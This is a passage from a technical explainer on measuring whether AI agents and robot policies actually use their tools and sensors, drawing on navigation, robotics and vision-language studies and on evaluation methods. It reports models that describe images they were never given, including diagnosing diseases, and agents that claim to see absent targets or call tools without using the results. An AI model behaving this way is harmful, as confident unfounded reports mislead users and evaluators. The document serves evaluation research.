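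A weaker remedy is to begin each game with a random number of idle moves. The game is still deterministic after that, and algorithms like the Brute still do well.

The Brute's results show that a good score is no evidence that an agent needs its sensor unless something in the task varies and only the sensor can reveal it. They don't show that ordinary reinforcement learning leads agents to exploit determinism, because the Brute's designers built it to do so.

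### Agents that never had a camera

In embodied question answering, an agent starts somewhere in a simulated house and receives a question such as "What color is the car?" It must move around until it can see the answer. *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA* (2018) compares such agents with simple programs that receive only the question. One program finds the same or most similar question in the training data and gives that question's most common answer. It was right 48.5% of the time.

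The best agent learned by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. It was right 53.6% of the time when it started 10 steps from the object and 44.3% when it started 50 steps away. The question-only program did well because all but 6 of the 933 test questions also appeared in the training data, often with one answer much more common than the rest.

The paper concludes that existing agents did not use their surroundings effectively. That seems right, but it doesn't mean they ignored their cameras. The best agent's accuracy dropped by about nine points when it started further away. The questions alone don't explain this drop, so what the agent saw probably did affect its answers, sometimes for the worse.

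Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018), in *Shifting the Baseline*, retrained several navigation and question-answering models with one input replaced by zeros. One of the models learned by imitation to follow written directions through photographs of real houses. In unfamiliar houses, the full model reached its destination 19.6% of the time, while a copy trained without vision reached it 22.1% of the time. In familiar houses, the full model did better, at 27.1% compared with 23.0%.

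The copy without vision still had access to its previous action and the possible moves. Routes in the training data follow regular patterns (for example, a left turn rarely immediately follows a right turn), and a model can learn these without visual input.

Vision helped more when the researchers changed the training method. In the runs above, the model practised only along correct routes. In another set of runs, it chose its own steps during training, so it saw more of each house and had to recover from mistakes. In new houses, the full model then succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 13.9% for the copy without vision. A poor result from a model with a camera can therefore mean that training taught it to use the camera badly, even though the images contain useful information.

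Whether an agent ignores its sensors also depends on the design of the test. In another benchmark, where developers placed objects at random, copies of the model that received only the question or only the view scored between 42% and 44%, close to chance, while the full model scored 88% or more. Thomason and colleagues recommend that researchers report results with each input removed in turn.

These models all learned from labelled answers or demonstrations. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) used reinforcement learning to train an agent that had no camera. It had to reach a point given as coordinates relative to its start, such as five metres north and two metres west. It sensed only its own change in position and direction after each step.

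The agent reached its goal 95.1% of the time in buildings it had never visited. Another team's sighted agent, which had a depth camera and had trained on more buildings, succeeded 94.0% of the time. The difference is within the margin of error.

The two agents differed much more in the routes they took. The researchers measured this with a score called SPL, which is zero for a failed attempt and, for a successful one, the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route taken. The blind agent scored 62.9 out of 100 and the sighted agent 83.0. Dividing these scores by the success rates gives averages for successful attempts of about 66% and 88%, so the blind agent's successful routes were roughly one and a half times as long as necessary.

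The blind agent used memory to make up for its missing camera. It stayed close to walls most of the time and could infer a collision when a forward step moved it less than usual. Without memory, its success rate was almost zero, and its performance kept improving until its memory covered about a thousand steps. When the researchers trained another copy in a single building with fixed coordinates, it memorized the shortest routes. It succeeded every time in that building but never in a new one. The Brute failed in a similar way when its game became unpredictable.

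The blind agent never had a camera, but its results suggest how a sighted agent could stop using its camera without anyone noticing. The sighted agent might still succeed about 95% of the time while its routes grew longer, and a developer who tracked only the success rate would miss the change.

### How joint positions can replace vision

Most robot arms have cameras that show the scene and *proprioception*, which reports the state of the robot's own body, such as its joint angles or gripper position. A policy trained by imitation learns to predict the demonstrator's next movement from both. If the demonstrations are similar, the gripper position alone may be enough to predict that movement, and the policy can learn to ignore the cameras and repeat a path regardless of where the objects are.

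*Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* (Zhao, Lu et al., 2025) reports a clear case of an agent ignoring its sensors while putting a pen into a holder. The researchers fine-tuned π0, a large robot model, on 300 demonstrations, all with the table at a height of 80 cm. The policy received camera images and readings of the robot's body position. It succeeded in all 30 trials at 80 cm, but failed all 30 at 72 cm and all 30 at 90 cm.

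The researchers then shifted the height reading by hand to match the change in table height. With this correction, the robot succeeded in all 60 trials at the new heights. The images must therefore have been good enough for the task, and the policy's errors came from the height reading.

The pen's position varied within a small area from trial to trial, so the policy probably used its camera images to find it. For height, the policy seems to have followed the gripper reading instead, which looks like partial disuse of the cameras.

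Removing the body readings before training raised average success across tasks from 0% to 85% at new table heights, and from 6% to 64% after a sideways shift of the objects or the robot's arms. At the original positions, policies with and without body readings both succeeded almost every time, so an ordinary test would have shown no difference.

The improvement depended on two conditions. First, the policy had to express each movement as a displacement of the gripper from its current position. With three other ways of expressing movements, the policy without body readings still succeeded every time in the original setting, but never after the change in height or position. Second, the cameras had to show everything relevant. At 90 cm, the pen policy without body readings succeeded in 17 of 30 trials with one ordinary wrist camera and in 29 of 30 with two wide-angle ones.

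A camera can also mislead a policy. When Zhao and colleagues raised the table to 100 cm, the policy without body readings failed every time with an overhead camera and succeeded every time with only wrist cameras. The overhead view changes with table height, but a wrist camera moves with the gripper and can keep the same view of the object. Removing sensors also has drawbacks. The researchers warn that a policy with only cameras may need more training after the background changes, and they report that a robot's unused arm sometimes moved unexpectedly.

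### Why training favours the joint readings

Lu and colleagues, whose imitation-trained policies made little use of vision when locating a target, explain the shortcut by how a network learns from its errors. In simplified form, the predicted movement is the sum of two contributions, *s* from the body readings and *v* from the images. Training reduces the squared difference between this sum and the demonstrated movement *a*:

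L = (a − s − v)²

The correction to *v* is proportional to 2(a − s − v). Suppose the demonstrated movement *a* is 1.0 and the images contribute nothing yet, so *v* is 0. This expression equals 2 if the body readings also contribute nothing, but only 0.2 if they have already brought *s* to 0.9. Once the network has learned to predict the movement from one input, little error remains for it to learn from the other.

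Agents tend to rely on body readings first because these are compact and precise. When a gripper closes, only a few pixels of the image may change, while the reading for its opening goes from 1 to 0. But body readings don't include an object's position, so relying on them alone fails when the robot has to find a target that has moved.

To see when vision was missing, the researchers had an image-only policy carry out an assembly task and, for ten time steps, replaced its actions with those of a policy that had both inputs. The replacement hardly affected success while the robot was moving steadily forward, but noticeably lowered it when the robot was locating the base or fitting the parts together.

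Their remedy estimates the probability ρ that the agent is switching movements at each moment, such as from approaching an object to grasping it. During training, it multiplies the update to the proprioceptive part of the network by (1 − ρ). If ρ is 0.9, that part receives a tenth of its usual update, which leaves more for the visual part to learn.

Across eight simulated tasks, the policy with images alone succeeded about 73% of the time on average. Adding body readings in the usual way lowered this to 63%, and adding them with the remedy raised it to 81%. The improvement supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, since hiding the body readings at random during training also brought the average to about 73%.

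These results are a reason to keep body readings in some robots. On a simulated threading task, which requires precise movement, the policy succeeded 53.0% of the time with the readings and the remedy, and 43.6% without the readings. However, Lu and colleagues started the gripper from the same position in every trial, so they did not test anything like the change in table height that made the pen robot fail.

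### A humanoid that reached with the wrong hand

A robot's starting posture can also become a shortcut. *Policy-Induced Hand Priors in Humanoid Dual-Arm Manipulation* (Jung and Park, 2026) studied a two-armed humanoid picking up an apple on its left or right. Its policy, based on the robot model GR00T-N1.5, learned from demonstrations in which people controlled the robot remotely. In the first set of demonstrations, the robot started in one posture when the apple was on the left and in another when it was on the right, so the policy could use the posture to choose a hand without finding the apple.

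The researchers collected new demonstrations from eight starting postures, each paired with apples on both sides. Average success across six test postures rose from 5.8% to 63.3% for a policy that used only a head-level camera, and from 14.2% to 72.5% for one that also used wrist cameras. The old and new training sets were about the same size, so more data does not explain the improvement.

From one starting posture, the retrained policy with wrist cameras still tended to take the shortcut, reaching with its right hand when the apple was on the left. Jung and Park traced this to two joints in the right arm by swapping those joints' starting angles with the angles from a similar posture that did not cause the problem.

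| Starting posture | Change to the right arm | Attempts with the right hand |
|---|---|---|
| Problem posture | None | 7 of 8 |
| Problem posture | Two key joints exchanged | 0 of 4 |
| Problem posture | Two other joints exchanged | 9 of 9 |
| Similar posture | None | 0 of 12 |
| Similar posture | Two key joints exchanged | 7 of 7 |
| Similar posture | Two other joints exchanged | 0 of 12 |

The counts are small, but the effect is consistent in both directions. Two joint angles were enough to make the agent choose the wrong hand or to stop it from doing so.

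The exchange doesn't show that the policy ignored its cameras, because moving the arm changes both what the cameras see and the joint readings. When the researchers covered the input from the right wrist camera, right-hand attempts for apples on the left fell from 97.1% to 40.5%, so that camera was contributing to the mistake. When they covered both wrist cameras, the robot succeeded only 20% of the time.

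### Black cameras and frozen cameras

Tests with faulty cameras show that other robot policies clearly depend on their cameras. In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) trained two robot models, π0.5 and GR00T, on demonstrations of simulated household tasks. Each policy had one camera on the scene and one on the robot's wrist. In a *blackout*, they replaced one camera's image with a black frame. In a *freeze*, they kept supplying the last image from before the fault. Unless stated otherwise, the figures below are for policies that also received body readings.

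Both policies succeeded more than 95% of the time on one group of tasks when their cameras worked. Across three groups of tasks, they succeeded much less often when faults began at the start of the attempt.

| Fault | Success, π0.5 | Success, GR00T |
|---|---|---|
| Scene camera black | 28.9% | 51.6% |
| Wrist camera black | 13.1% | 12.2% |
| Scene camera frozen | 5.8–9.3% across the two models | |
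| Wrist camera frozen | 0–3.6% across the two models | |

A black image is unlike anything in the demonstrations, so part of the drop could come from its unfamiliarity. A second experiment avoided most of that problem by making the objects invisible to one camera while leaving the rest of its picture intact. Policies without body readings needed to see the objects from the wrist. Hiding the objects from the wrist camera reduced these policies' success to between 0% and 2.7%, even though the scene camera still showed them. Hiding them from the scene camera left success between 36.0% and 57.3%.

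The two kinds of fault also caused different accidents. On one group of tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 21.3% of attempts when the wrist camera's image was black and in none when it was frozen. It disturbed other objects in 5.3% of attempts with a black image and 42.7% with a frozen one. It also pressed on something with over 100 newtons of force for several steps in a row in 36% of attempts with a frozen image, but never with a black one. GR00T exceeded a joint's speed limit in 3.3% of attempts with a black wrist image and 82.0% with a frozen one.

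A frozen image is valid but increasingly out of date. For the first 20 steps after a wrist camera froze, the policies' movements were almost the same as with a working camera, but by steps 50 to 79 they were hardly similar. A frozen picture of the bedside monitor could mislead the hospital agent in the same way as an outdated laboratory result.

Body readings, which had misled the pen robot, helped here. When the wrist camera went black after the gripper had closed on an object, π0.5 dropped the object in 4.0% of attempts with body readings and 28.7% without them. For GR00T, the figures were 6.7% and 42.7%. When the wrist camera froze instead, success stayed near zero with or without the readings.

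Suh and colleagues also tested π0.5 on a real robot putting a block in a bowl, with ten trials for each condition. It succeeded ten times with working cameras, nine times with a black scene camera and five times with a frozen scene camera. It failed every trial with a black or frozen wrist camera. In two of the nine successes with a black scene camera, the robot touched something it should not have, so success does not rule out a problem.

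Training can reduce a policy's dependence on its cameras. When the researchers blacked out a camera in 20% of π0.5's training examples, success rose from 2.7% to 53.0% with a frozen scene camera and from 0% to 30.0% with a frozen wrist camera. But some physical risks increased. With a frozen wrist camera, one policy without body readings touched other objects in about 10% of steps, up from about 6%. Such training also makes later tests harder to interpret, because a policy that copes with a black image may still rely on the camera when the camera works.

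All the robot policies in these studies learned by imitation, so the studies can't show whether reinforcement learning would strengthen or weaken the shortcut. The table sorts the agents by how they learned and whether they had the sensor in question.

| Study | Agent | Training | Use of the sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* | The Brute | Trial and error on the game score | Recorded the screen but did not need it |
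| *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA* | Question-only programs | Labelled answers | Never had a camera |
| Thomason and colleagues | Navigation models without vision | Imitation | Trained with images replaced by zeros |
| Wijmans and colleagues | Blind navigation agent | Reinforcement learning | Never had a camera |
| Zhao and colleagues | Pen robot | Imitation | Had cameras but followed its height reading |
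| Lu and colleagues | Robot arms | Imitation | Had cameras but underused them when locating targets |
| Jung and Park | Two-armed humanoid | Imitation | Had cameras, but its posture often decided the hand |
| Suh and colleagues | Robot arms | Imitation | Had cameras and depended on them |

### Describing images that are not there

General-purpose AI models can also answer questions about a picture when none is provided. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. These models learn from large collections of text and images in several stages, and the study does not separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the other stages.

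The researchers call an answer a *mirage* if it describes a missing image without any sign of doubt. They asked each model 200 questions, such as whether a chest X-ray was abnormal, without attaching an image. On average, the models produced mirages more than 60% of the time. When the prompt also told them to rely on the visual evidence, most produced them 90% to 100% of the time.

The researchers told Gemini-3-Pro that a medical image was attached when none was, and asked it for a diagnosis, 200 times for each of five kinds of image. "Normal" was among the most common answers, as was giving no diagnosis, but diseases were more common in total. They included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. If a patient's photograph of a mole failed to upload, the model might still diagnose cancer.

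A mirage is a failure to notice that an input is missing. To find out how much of a benchmark models can answer in this state, Asadi and colleagues define a *mirage score*:

mirage score = (accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images) × 100%

GPT-5.1, for example, correctly answered 456 of 1,042 questions (43.8%) about microscope images without seeing the images. With the images it scored 61.5%, so its mirage score, the first percentage divided by the second, is about 71%. Across six benchmarks, four models had average mirage scores of about 70% to 80%. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, and the medical benchmarks were towards the top of that range.

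The score does not correct for lucky guesses, so some of these figures look worse than they are. One of the medical benchmarks consists of yes-or-no questions about radiology images. A model that scored 80% with the images and 50% by guessing without them would have a mirage score of 62.5%, even if it used every image it was given.

Researchers took a small language model that cannot process images and trained it on 100,000 questions and answers about chest X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it outperformed all the leading models that had access to the X-rays, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Luck cannot explain this result, so the model must have learned patterns in the wording of the questions and answers. Like the blind navigation agent, it had no images to ignore, so its success is evidence about the benchmark and not about how other models use X-rays.

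Asking a model to guess can understate how much a question's wording reveals about the answer. GPT-5.1 did worse in most categories when the researchers told it the image was missing and asked for its best guess than when they left the image out without comment.

A model that can answer a benchmark's questions from their wording alone may still use the images when it has them. Asadi and colleagues state that they do not claim models never use images, and some of their results show that models do. They removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without an image. On MMMU-Pro, a test covering 30 academic subjects, this left 428 of 1,730 questions. With the images restored, the three models answered between 67% and 73% of these correctly. That is far more than guessing would produce, so the images must have changed many of their answers.

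The microscope questions gave a different result. After the same filtering, 240 questions remained, and GPT-5.1 answered only 15.4% of them correctly with the images, less than the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. It may have ignored the images or looked at them and been unable to interpret them, and accuracy alone isn't enough to determine which.

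## How can reliance on a tool or sensor be measured?

The most direct way to measure reliance is to replace the tool's result with a different valid one and check whether the agent's answer changes to match. Easier methods include counting calls, checking whether answers contain the returned evidence, and comparing accuracy with and without the tool. These can help an engineer notice a change, but an agent that ignores what its tool returns can still score well on all of them.

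### Counting calls and matching answers

The tool-use rate and the number of calls per task are the weakest measures, because neither depends on what the agent does after the call. *Learning to Zoom Efficiently with a Contrastive Curriculum* (2026) reports tool-use rates of 99% and 100% for two image agents. It also describes a model that guessed from the full picture, zoomed imprecisely and then "verified" its guess. The researchers never saw it change its guess because of the zoomed-in image.

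A somewhat better measure is the share of answers that contain something the tool returned, which Sun and Kazakov counted for their knowledge-graph agent. This share can overstate reliance, because an agent may quote a fact it could have given without the tool, or understate it, because an agent may use a result without quoting it. If the hospital agent orders 30 mEq because it read a potassium level of 3.2, it has used the result, but the order doesn't contain "3.2".

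### Comparing accuracy with and without the tool

The tool-on/tool-off gap is the difference between a model's accuracy with its tool switched on and the same model's accuracy with it switched off. For example, an evaluator could take 900 tasks on which an agent called its tool and run them again with the tool off.

| | Right without the tool | Wrong without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Right with the tool | 640 | 35 |
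| Wrong with the tool | 25 | 200 |

The tool repaired 35 answers and harmed 25, a net gain of 10 tasks, or about 1.1 percentage points. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired right-or-wrong results, uses only the 60 tasks whose outcome changed. If the tool made no difference, repairs and harms would be equally likely. The test statistic is

χ² = (|35 − 25| − 1)² / (35 + 25) = 81/60 = 1.35

The 1 subtracted in the numerator is a continuity correction, which allows for the counts being whole numbers. To meet the usual 5% standard, the statistic would have to reach about 3.84, which would take 39 repairs and 21 harms among 60 changed outcomes. These results therefore don't establish a gain, but they don't establish that the tool is useless either, since a 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about −0.6 to 2.8 points.

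Some of the 60 changes may be chance, so the evaluator should also run the tool-off condition twice and count how many outcomes change.

An agent can also rely heavily on its tool when the gap is small, because the gap measures only how much the tool adds to accuracy. The agent might use the tool's result on all 900 tasks, including the 640 it could have solved anyway and the 25 where the result misled it.

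### When switching off the tool confuses the agent

Taking a tool away can cause errors of its own, which makes the tool look more useful than it is. Ma and colleagues described a zoom tool to two image models but prevented them from using it. Accuracy fell from 48.4% to 42.6% for Qwen2.5-VL and from 53.0% to 40.0% for Qwen3-VL, compared with a prompt that did not mention the tool. With a working tool, Qwen3-VL scored 61.2%. The gap between its scores with and without the tool is therefore 8.2 points if the evaluator leaves the tool out of the prompt and 21.2 points if the evaluator describes the tool but blocks it. Ma and colleagues use the first comparison.

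Guo and colleagues ran a more revealing test on DeepEyesV2, an image agent that writes and runs code. In one condition, they instructed the agent not to use code. In another, the agent wrote code as usual, but they replaced the code's output with an empty placeholder before the agent gave its final answer.

| Test | Tool working | Code forbidden | Code written, result blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA (charts) | 88.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% |
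| TreeBench (real-world pictures) | 41.5% | 33.1% | 39.0% |

Forbidding code lowered the ChartQA score by 4.8 points, but blanking the results lowered it by only 1.0. Most of the tool's apparent benefit therefore didn't depend on what the tool returned. Writing code may have helped the agent reason, or the ban may have disrupted a trained habit. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but in either case an evaluator who had run only the first two conditions would have overestimated how much the agent relied on the tool's output.

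### Separating a better model from a more useful tool

An agent's score can rise during training because the model has improved, because the tool has become more useful to it, or both. Ma and colleagues' framework, Measure-Explain-Diagnose, separates these by testing many versions of the agent with and without the tool. Its first step uses a simple identity:

change in accuracy with the tool = change in accuracy without it + change in the gap

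Suppose an agent's accuracy rises from 60% to 70% with the tool and from 55% to 67% without it. Accuracy without the tool has risen by 12 points, but the tool's benefit has fallen from five points to three, so accuracy with the tool has risen by only ten.

Ma and colleagues add up the size of each kind of change over training and calculate the tool's share of the total, which was 0.30 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.22 for Qwen3-VL. Because the calculation ignores the direction of change, someone who saw only the ratio could mistake Qwen3-VL's 0.22 for a benefit, when it mostly reflects a shrinking advantage from the tool.

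The second step explains the gap by sorting questions according to whether the model was right without the tool, whether it called the tool when it was available, and whether it was then right. A repair is a question the model got wrong without the tool but right when the tool was available, and a harm is the reverse. Repairs and harms are measured separately for questions where the model called the tool and questions where it didn't, which gives four quantities. Over training, harms decreased in both models. Repairs after a call levelled off in Qwen2.5-VL and declined in Qwen3-VL. Ma and colleagues conclude that training mostly taught the models to avoid being harmed by the tool, and did little to help them solve problems they couldn't solve without it.

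The third step diagnoses why one of these quantities changed. For repairs after a call, it multiplies three shares:

repairs = (share wrong without the tool) × (share of those with a call) × (share of those calls that end in a right answer)

If we add to the 900 tasks another 100 on which the agent makes no call and is wrong with or without the tool, the agent is wrong without the tool on 335 of 1,000 tasks. It makes a call on 235 of those (70%), and 35 of the 235 calls (15%) lead to a right answer. Multiplying the three shares, 0.335, 0.70 and 0.15, gives 0.035, or 35 repairs per 1,000 tasks. The second share falls if the agent stops calling the tool, and the third should fall if it keeps calling but stops using the results.

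The third share can also fall without the model getting worse at using the tool. As the model improves, it learns to answer the easier questions without the tool, so the ones it still gets wrong without the tool are harder to correct with it. Ma and colleagues therefore also tracked a fixed group of questions, those each model had failed without the tool before training. The success rate of tool calls rose substantially on that group but hardly improved on questions the model still couldn't answer without the tool.

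They then examined 370 cases across three benchmarks in which Qwen2.5-VL was wrong without the tool both before and after training, and still wrong after training when the tool was available. The model made no call in 271 of these cases. Two of the researchers had judged that it should have zoomed in 82 of a sample of 100, which suggests about 220 missed calls. In the other 99 cases, the model did call the tool. It chose the wrong part of the picture in 52 and chose the right part but answered wrongly in 37. In the remaining 10, the target was still too hard to make out. More training in where to crop might help with the 52, but it wouldn't reduce the missed calls.

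Guo and colleagues sort outcomes into the same four cells as the 900-task example, but count only tasks on which the agent called a tool. DeepEyesV2's tool calls repaired 9.3% of answers and harmed 9.4%, compared with the same agent forbidden to use code. Thyme, another image agent that writes code, repaired 4.5% and harmed 4.0%. These results agree with Ma and colleagues' finding that the net benefit is small. However, both agents were tested only after training, so the results can't show whether either one relied on its tools more at an earlier stage. The results also leave out tasks without a tool call, which made up most of the persistent failures in Qwen2.5-VL.

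The finding that 93% of the problems DeepEyesV2 solved with tools were also solvable without them depends on a generous definition of "solvable". A problem counted if either DeepEyesV2 without tools or a separately trained text-only model solved it. Of the ChartQA questions that DeepEyesV2 answered correctly with tools, it missed 9.9% without them, but only 2.4% were missed by both it and the text-only model. The text-only model's correct answers show that a question doesn't require a tool, but not that DeepEyesV2 could answer it without one.

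### How an average can hide rare dependence

The overall figure also combines results from very different tasks. Both tool-free setups missed 0.7% of the questions DeepEyesV2 solved with tools on OCRBench, a text-reading test, and 25.7% on MathVision, a visual math test.

The contrast can be much larger within a benchmark. Zhao and colleagues sorted image questions by whether a zoom tool helped. Access to the tool raised Qwen3-VL's average accuracy from 57.15% to 63.31%, but accuracy rose from 12.05% to 83.06% on questions where the tool was beneficial and fell from 88.55% to 36.14% on those where it tended to mislead the model. Part of this contrast comes from the sorting itself, which used the same model's results with and without the tool. Still, the average alone would not show that the tool was essential for one group of questions and harmful for another.

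The 900-task example could hide a similar pattern. Suppose 30 of the 35 repairs, and none of the harms, involve patients admitted that morning. For those patients, the McNemar statistic is 29²/30, or about 28, very strong evidence that the agent needs the tool. The evaluator has to choose such groups before seeing the results, because an evaluator who searches through enough groups will eventually find one that looks impressive by chance.

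### Changing what the tool returns

An evaluator can avoid many of the problems with removal by letting the agent make its call and intervening afterwards. One method is to ask for an answer immediately before the call and another after the agent has seen the result. *TACO* (2026) scores each call by the difference between the two. Since both answers come from the same attempt, the comparison accounts for anything the agent had already worked out. However, the agent also reasons more after the call, so the difference measures the combined value of the result and the extra reasoning.

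Replacing a result with a different valid one, as in the earlier replay of the potassium searches, isolates the result's effect more cleanly. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) applies a similar principle to search agents given unreliable evidence. It changes only the evidence returned and keeps the prompt, tools, possible actions and interaction budget fixed, so differences in performance can be attributed to the evidence.

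The hospital agent should order 70 mEq when the potassium result is replaced with 2.8. Counting any changed order as reliance is too lenient, because an agent that switches from 30 to 50 mEq hasn't followed the new value. The evaluator should also replay the attempts with the original result. If 8 of 950 orders change in that replay, 10 changes with the substituted value are little evidence of reliance.

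The new result also has to be believable in context. If the doctor's message mentions a level of 3.2 and the database returns 2.8, a careful agent might ask about the discrepancy and leave the order unchanged, even though it used the database result. An image agent may likewise keep its answer after receiving an unhelpful crop, because it can still see the original picture.

*Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* tests what image agents write about a substituted crop. Using questions from V\*, a visual search test, the researchers replaced each agent's first crop with either one centred on the target or a random one that didn't contain it. They checked whether the agent's next piece of reasoning correctly stated whether the target was visible. They trained their own agent, FaithTwI, on questions chosen to need zooming.

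| Agent | Denied seeing a visible target | Claimed to see an absent target | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 1.6% | 98.8% | 50.0% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 2.3% | 56.9% | 70.8% |
| CodeV | 87.9% | 0.7% | 55.2% |
| FaithTwI | 8.7% | 2.2% | 94.5% |

DeepEyes nearly always claimed to see the target, so it would have looked almost perfect if the researchers had used only crops that contained the target. CodeV usually denied seeing it and would have looked almost perfect if they had used only random crops. The first three agents called their tools on more than 94% of questions, but zooming raised their accuracy by at most 3.0 points on the tests the researchers compared.

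The researchers also repeated DeepEyes's training and ran the substitution test during it. At the start, the agent claimed to see the target in 75.4% of the crops that contained it and 51.7% of those that didn't, a difference of about 24 points. By the end, it claimed to see the target in every crop, whether or not the target was there. Over the same period, its accuracy without the tool rose from 71.9% to 83.3%. This is unusually direct evidence that the agent stopped relying on the tool's output, because its statements depended somewhat on the crop before training and not at all afterwards, even though it kept calling the tool.

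The test measures only what the agent writes about the crop, and the final answer may depend on something else. In one case, CodeV cropped the right area, wrote that the target was not in it, zoomed again and answered correctly. An evaluator also has to check the answer to know whether it relies on the tool.

### What the tests reveal about reasoning

*On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) calls stated reasoning faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the answer. None of these measures fully establishes faithfulness in this sense. Call counts show only that the agent made requests, and the agent may quote a tool's result after it has already reached its answer. A difference in accuracy between runs with and without the tool shows that access to the tool had an effect, but not which part of the interaction caused it.

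Substitution can show that the result caused the output to change, but different internal processes could produce the same change. The hospital agent might subtract the level from 3.5 and multiply, or it might have memorised a dose for each level. Both versions would pass a test on familiar values, but only the first would be likely to handle unusual values.

Zhao and colleagues' score for redundant crops is also limited because the agent never writes anything new in response to the random crops. They describe the score as a proxy for dependence, not a direct measure of what a tool call contributed.

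These tests are still needed even with tools that try to read a model's internal activity. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) judges such tools by whether they help a second model predict how the first would respond to a changed input, but notes that someone with access to the first model could make the change and see what happens. An engineer who can rerun the agent can do this.

### Testing a sensor

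With a sensor there are no calls to count, so the evaluator has to alter the readings themselves. Four alterations are common.

| Alteration | What the policy receives | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | A black image, zeros or no input | The policy may fail because the input is unfamiliar |
| Freezing | The last valid reading, repeated | Nothing differs at first, so a short test may miss the effect |
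| Noise | The real reading with random errors added | A weak effect may mean that the information survived the noise |
| Exchange | A valid reading from another episode | It tests nothing if the two episodes call for the same action |

Exchanging readings is usually the best test of whether their content matters, because each reading looks normal on its own. This is the sensor equivalent of substituting a different potassium level. The exchanged image may still conflict with the robot's joint readings, so the most convincing result is a movement that suits the scene in that image, rather than just a failed task.

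*Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) describes a robot policy with an extra input meant to represent the scene in the same way from any camera angle. The policy behaved similarly whether this input matched the scene, was exchanged for one from a shuffled set, or never changed. The researchers inferred that the policy wasn't using the input's content, probably because it still had the ordinary images. If they had only removed the input, the result could have misled them, because the policy might have needed something in that position whatever its content.

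Counting how often a policy's action changes when its camera image is blank can understate how much the policy depends on the camera. *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* (2026) shows models each road scene under eight image conditions with the same prompt. A synthetic policy built to depend on the image changed its action in only 8.3% of scenes when the image was blank, because most of the scenes were symmetrical. For the same policy, Cramér's V, which measures the association between image condition and action on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.61. The paper also counts refusals separately from changed decisions, because a model that refuses to answer about a blank image has not necessarily changed its choice of action.

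The choice of tasks matters as much as the alteration, because an input's importance shows clearly only when no other input carries the same information. In *Let It Be Simple*, one group of tasks changes the target object but keeps the layout fixed, so the robot can often succeed without images. In another group, the scenes are identical and only the written instruction identifies the task, and removing the instruction cut success to 8.8%.

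Tests on recorded data can also miss a dependence that matters in practice. When *Let It Be Simple* removed the arm's position readings, the policy still followed recorded demonstrations about as accurately as the full policy, but it failed when it controlled the robot. On a running robot, each small error changes what the policy observes next, which doesn't happen in a recording. A sensor test should therefore include attempts in which the policy is in control.

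### Writing test items that need the tool

All of these tests work better on items whose answers the agent can get only through the tool. If the tool is a database, the evaluator can invent the facts in it. For the hospital agent, the evaluator can create fictional patients and draw each potassium level at random from the ten one-decimal values from 2.5 to 3.4. The correct doses then range from 10 to 100 mEq, and an agent that always orders 30 mEq will be right only about 10% of the time. Other patients in the database should have different levels, so that looking up the wrong record usually leads to the wrong dose. The prompt must not contain the level, and the evaluator should keep the patients out of the training data.

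Pictures are harder, because the agent can see the whole image and may make out the detail without zooming. FaithTwI built its training questions with a series of checks that would also suit a test. It located small objects in high-resolution pictures and had a model write questions about fine details, such as the text on a sign. The model then had to identify the intended object from the question and settle on an answer using close-up crops. Finally, the model tried to answer without any picture, and questions it answered correctly were discarded. Chance can affect the result of a single blind attempt, so a test should use several, particularly when there are few possible answers.

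Passing these checks doesn't guarantee that the agent being tested needs to zoom. The researchers therefore had that agent answer each question several times with the whole picture alone, and several times with the correct crop supplied as well. They kept a question only if

(accuracy with the crop) − (accuracy without it) ≥ δ

where δ is a chosen minimum improvement. Because they supply the crop, this measures whether the evidence helps, regardless of whether the agent would have found it.

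They also made unanswerable versions by blurring or covering the relevant part of the picture. The correct response to these is to say that the question can't be answered. An agent could learn to give up whenever it sees a blur, so they made matching versions with the same damage elsewhere and the answer still visible. The hospital equivalent would include patients with no potassium result on file, for whom the agent should report the missing value, and patients missing some other result that doesn't affect the dose.

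The evaluator has to repeat the comparison with and without the crop for each new version of the agent, because a better model may be able to read details that an earlier one had to enlarge. Questions about randomly generated potassium levels don't go out of date this way, as long as the values stay out of the training data.

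## Can the change be caught before release?

A developer can usually catch a large drop in tool use before release by tracking tool use separately from the score. Rare misuse is harder to catch, and so is an agent that keeps calling its tool but ignores the result. During training, the developer can plot tool use for each type of task and run test items that require the tool at every checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights). With a release candidate, the developer can break or remove a tool or sensor to see how the candidate responds, then compare it with the current model on realistic traffic.

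### Watching tool use during training

An overall tool-use rate can hide a sharp drop in tool use on one type of task. Suppose 5% of the hospital agent's training tasks concern potassium, and the agent goes from searching the laboratory results on 95% of them to never searching. The overall rate falls by less than five percentage points, while a rate tracked separately for potassium tasks falls to zero.

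The developer also has to test often enough. Sun and Kazakov's knowledge-graph agent collapsed between two tests 50 steps apart, so they never saw the collapse in progress. If they had tested only every 100 steps, they would also have missed the agent's best version.

Suppose an agent's tool-use rate falls steadily from 44% to zero over 50 steps, about as large a drop as the Llama agent's, and the developer samples 200 attempts every 10 steps. After 10 steps, the rate is down about 9 points, which is less than two standard errors and could be chance. After 20 steps, it is down about 18 points, or more than three standard errors, so the developer has clear evidence of the decline 30 steps before the rate reaches zero.

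Training already produces new attempts at every step, so counting the tool calls in them takes very little extra work. Tests that alter a tool's result take more work because someone has to run them separately. A reasonable compromise is to run a small set of these tests at every checkpoint, such as 100 fictional patients with random potassium levels, and to save checkpoints more often once the number of calls starts to change.

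### A possible early sign of unstable training

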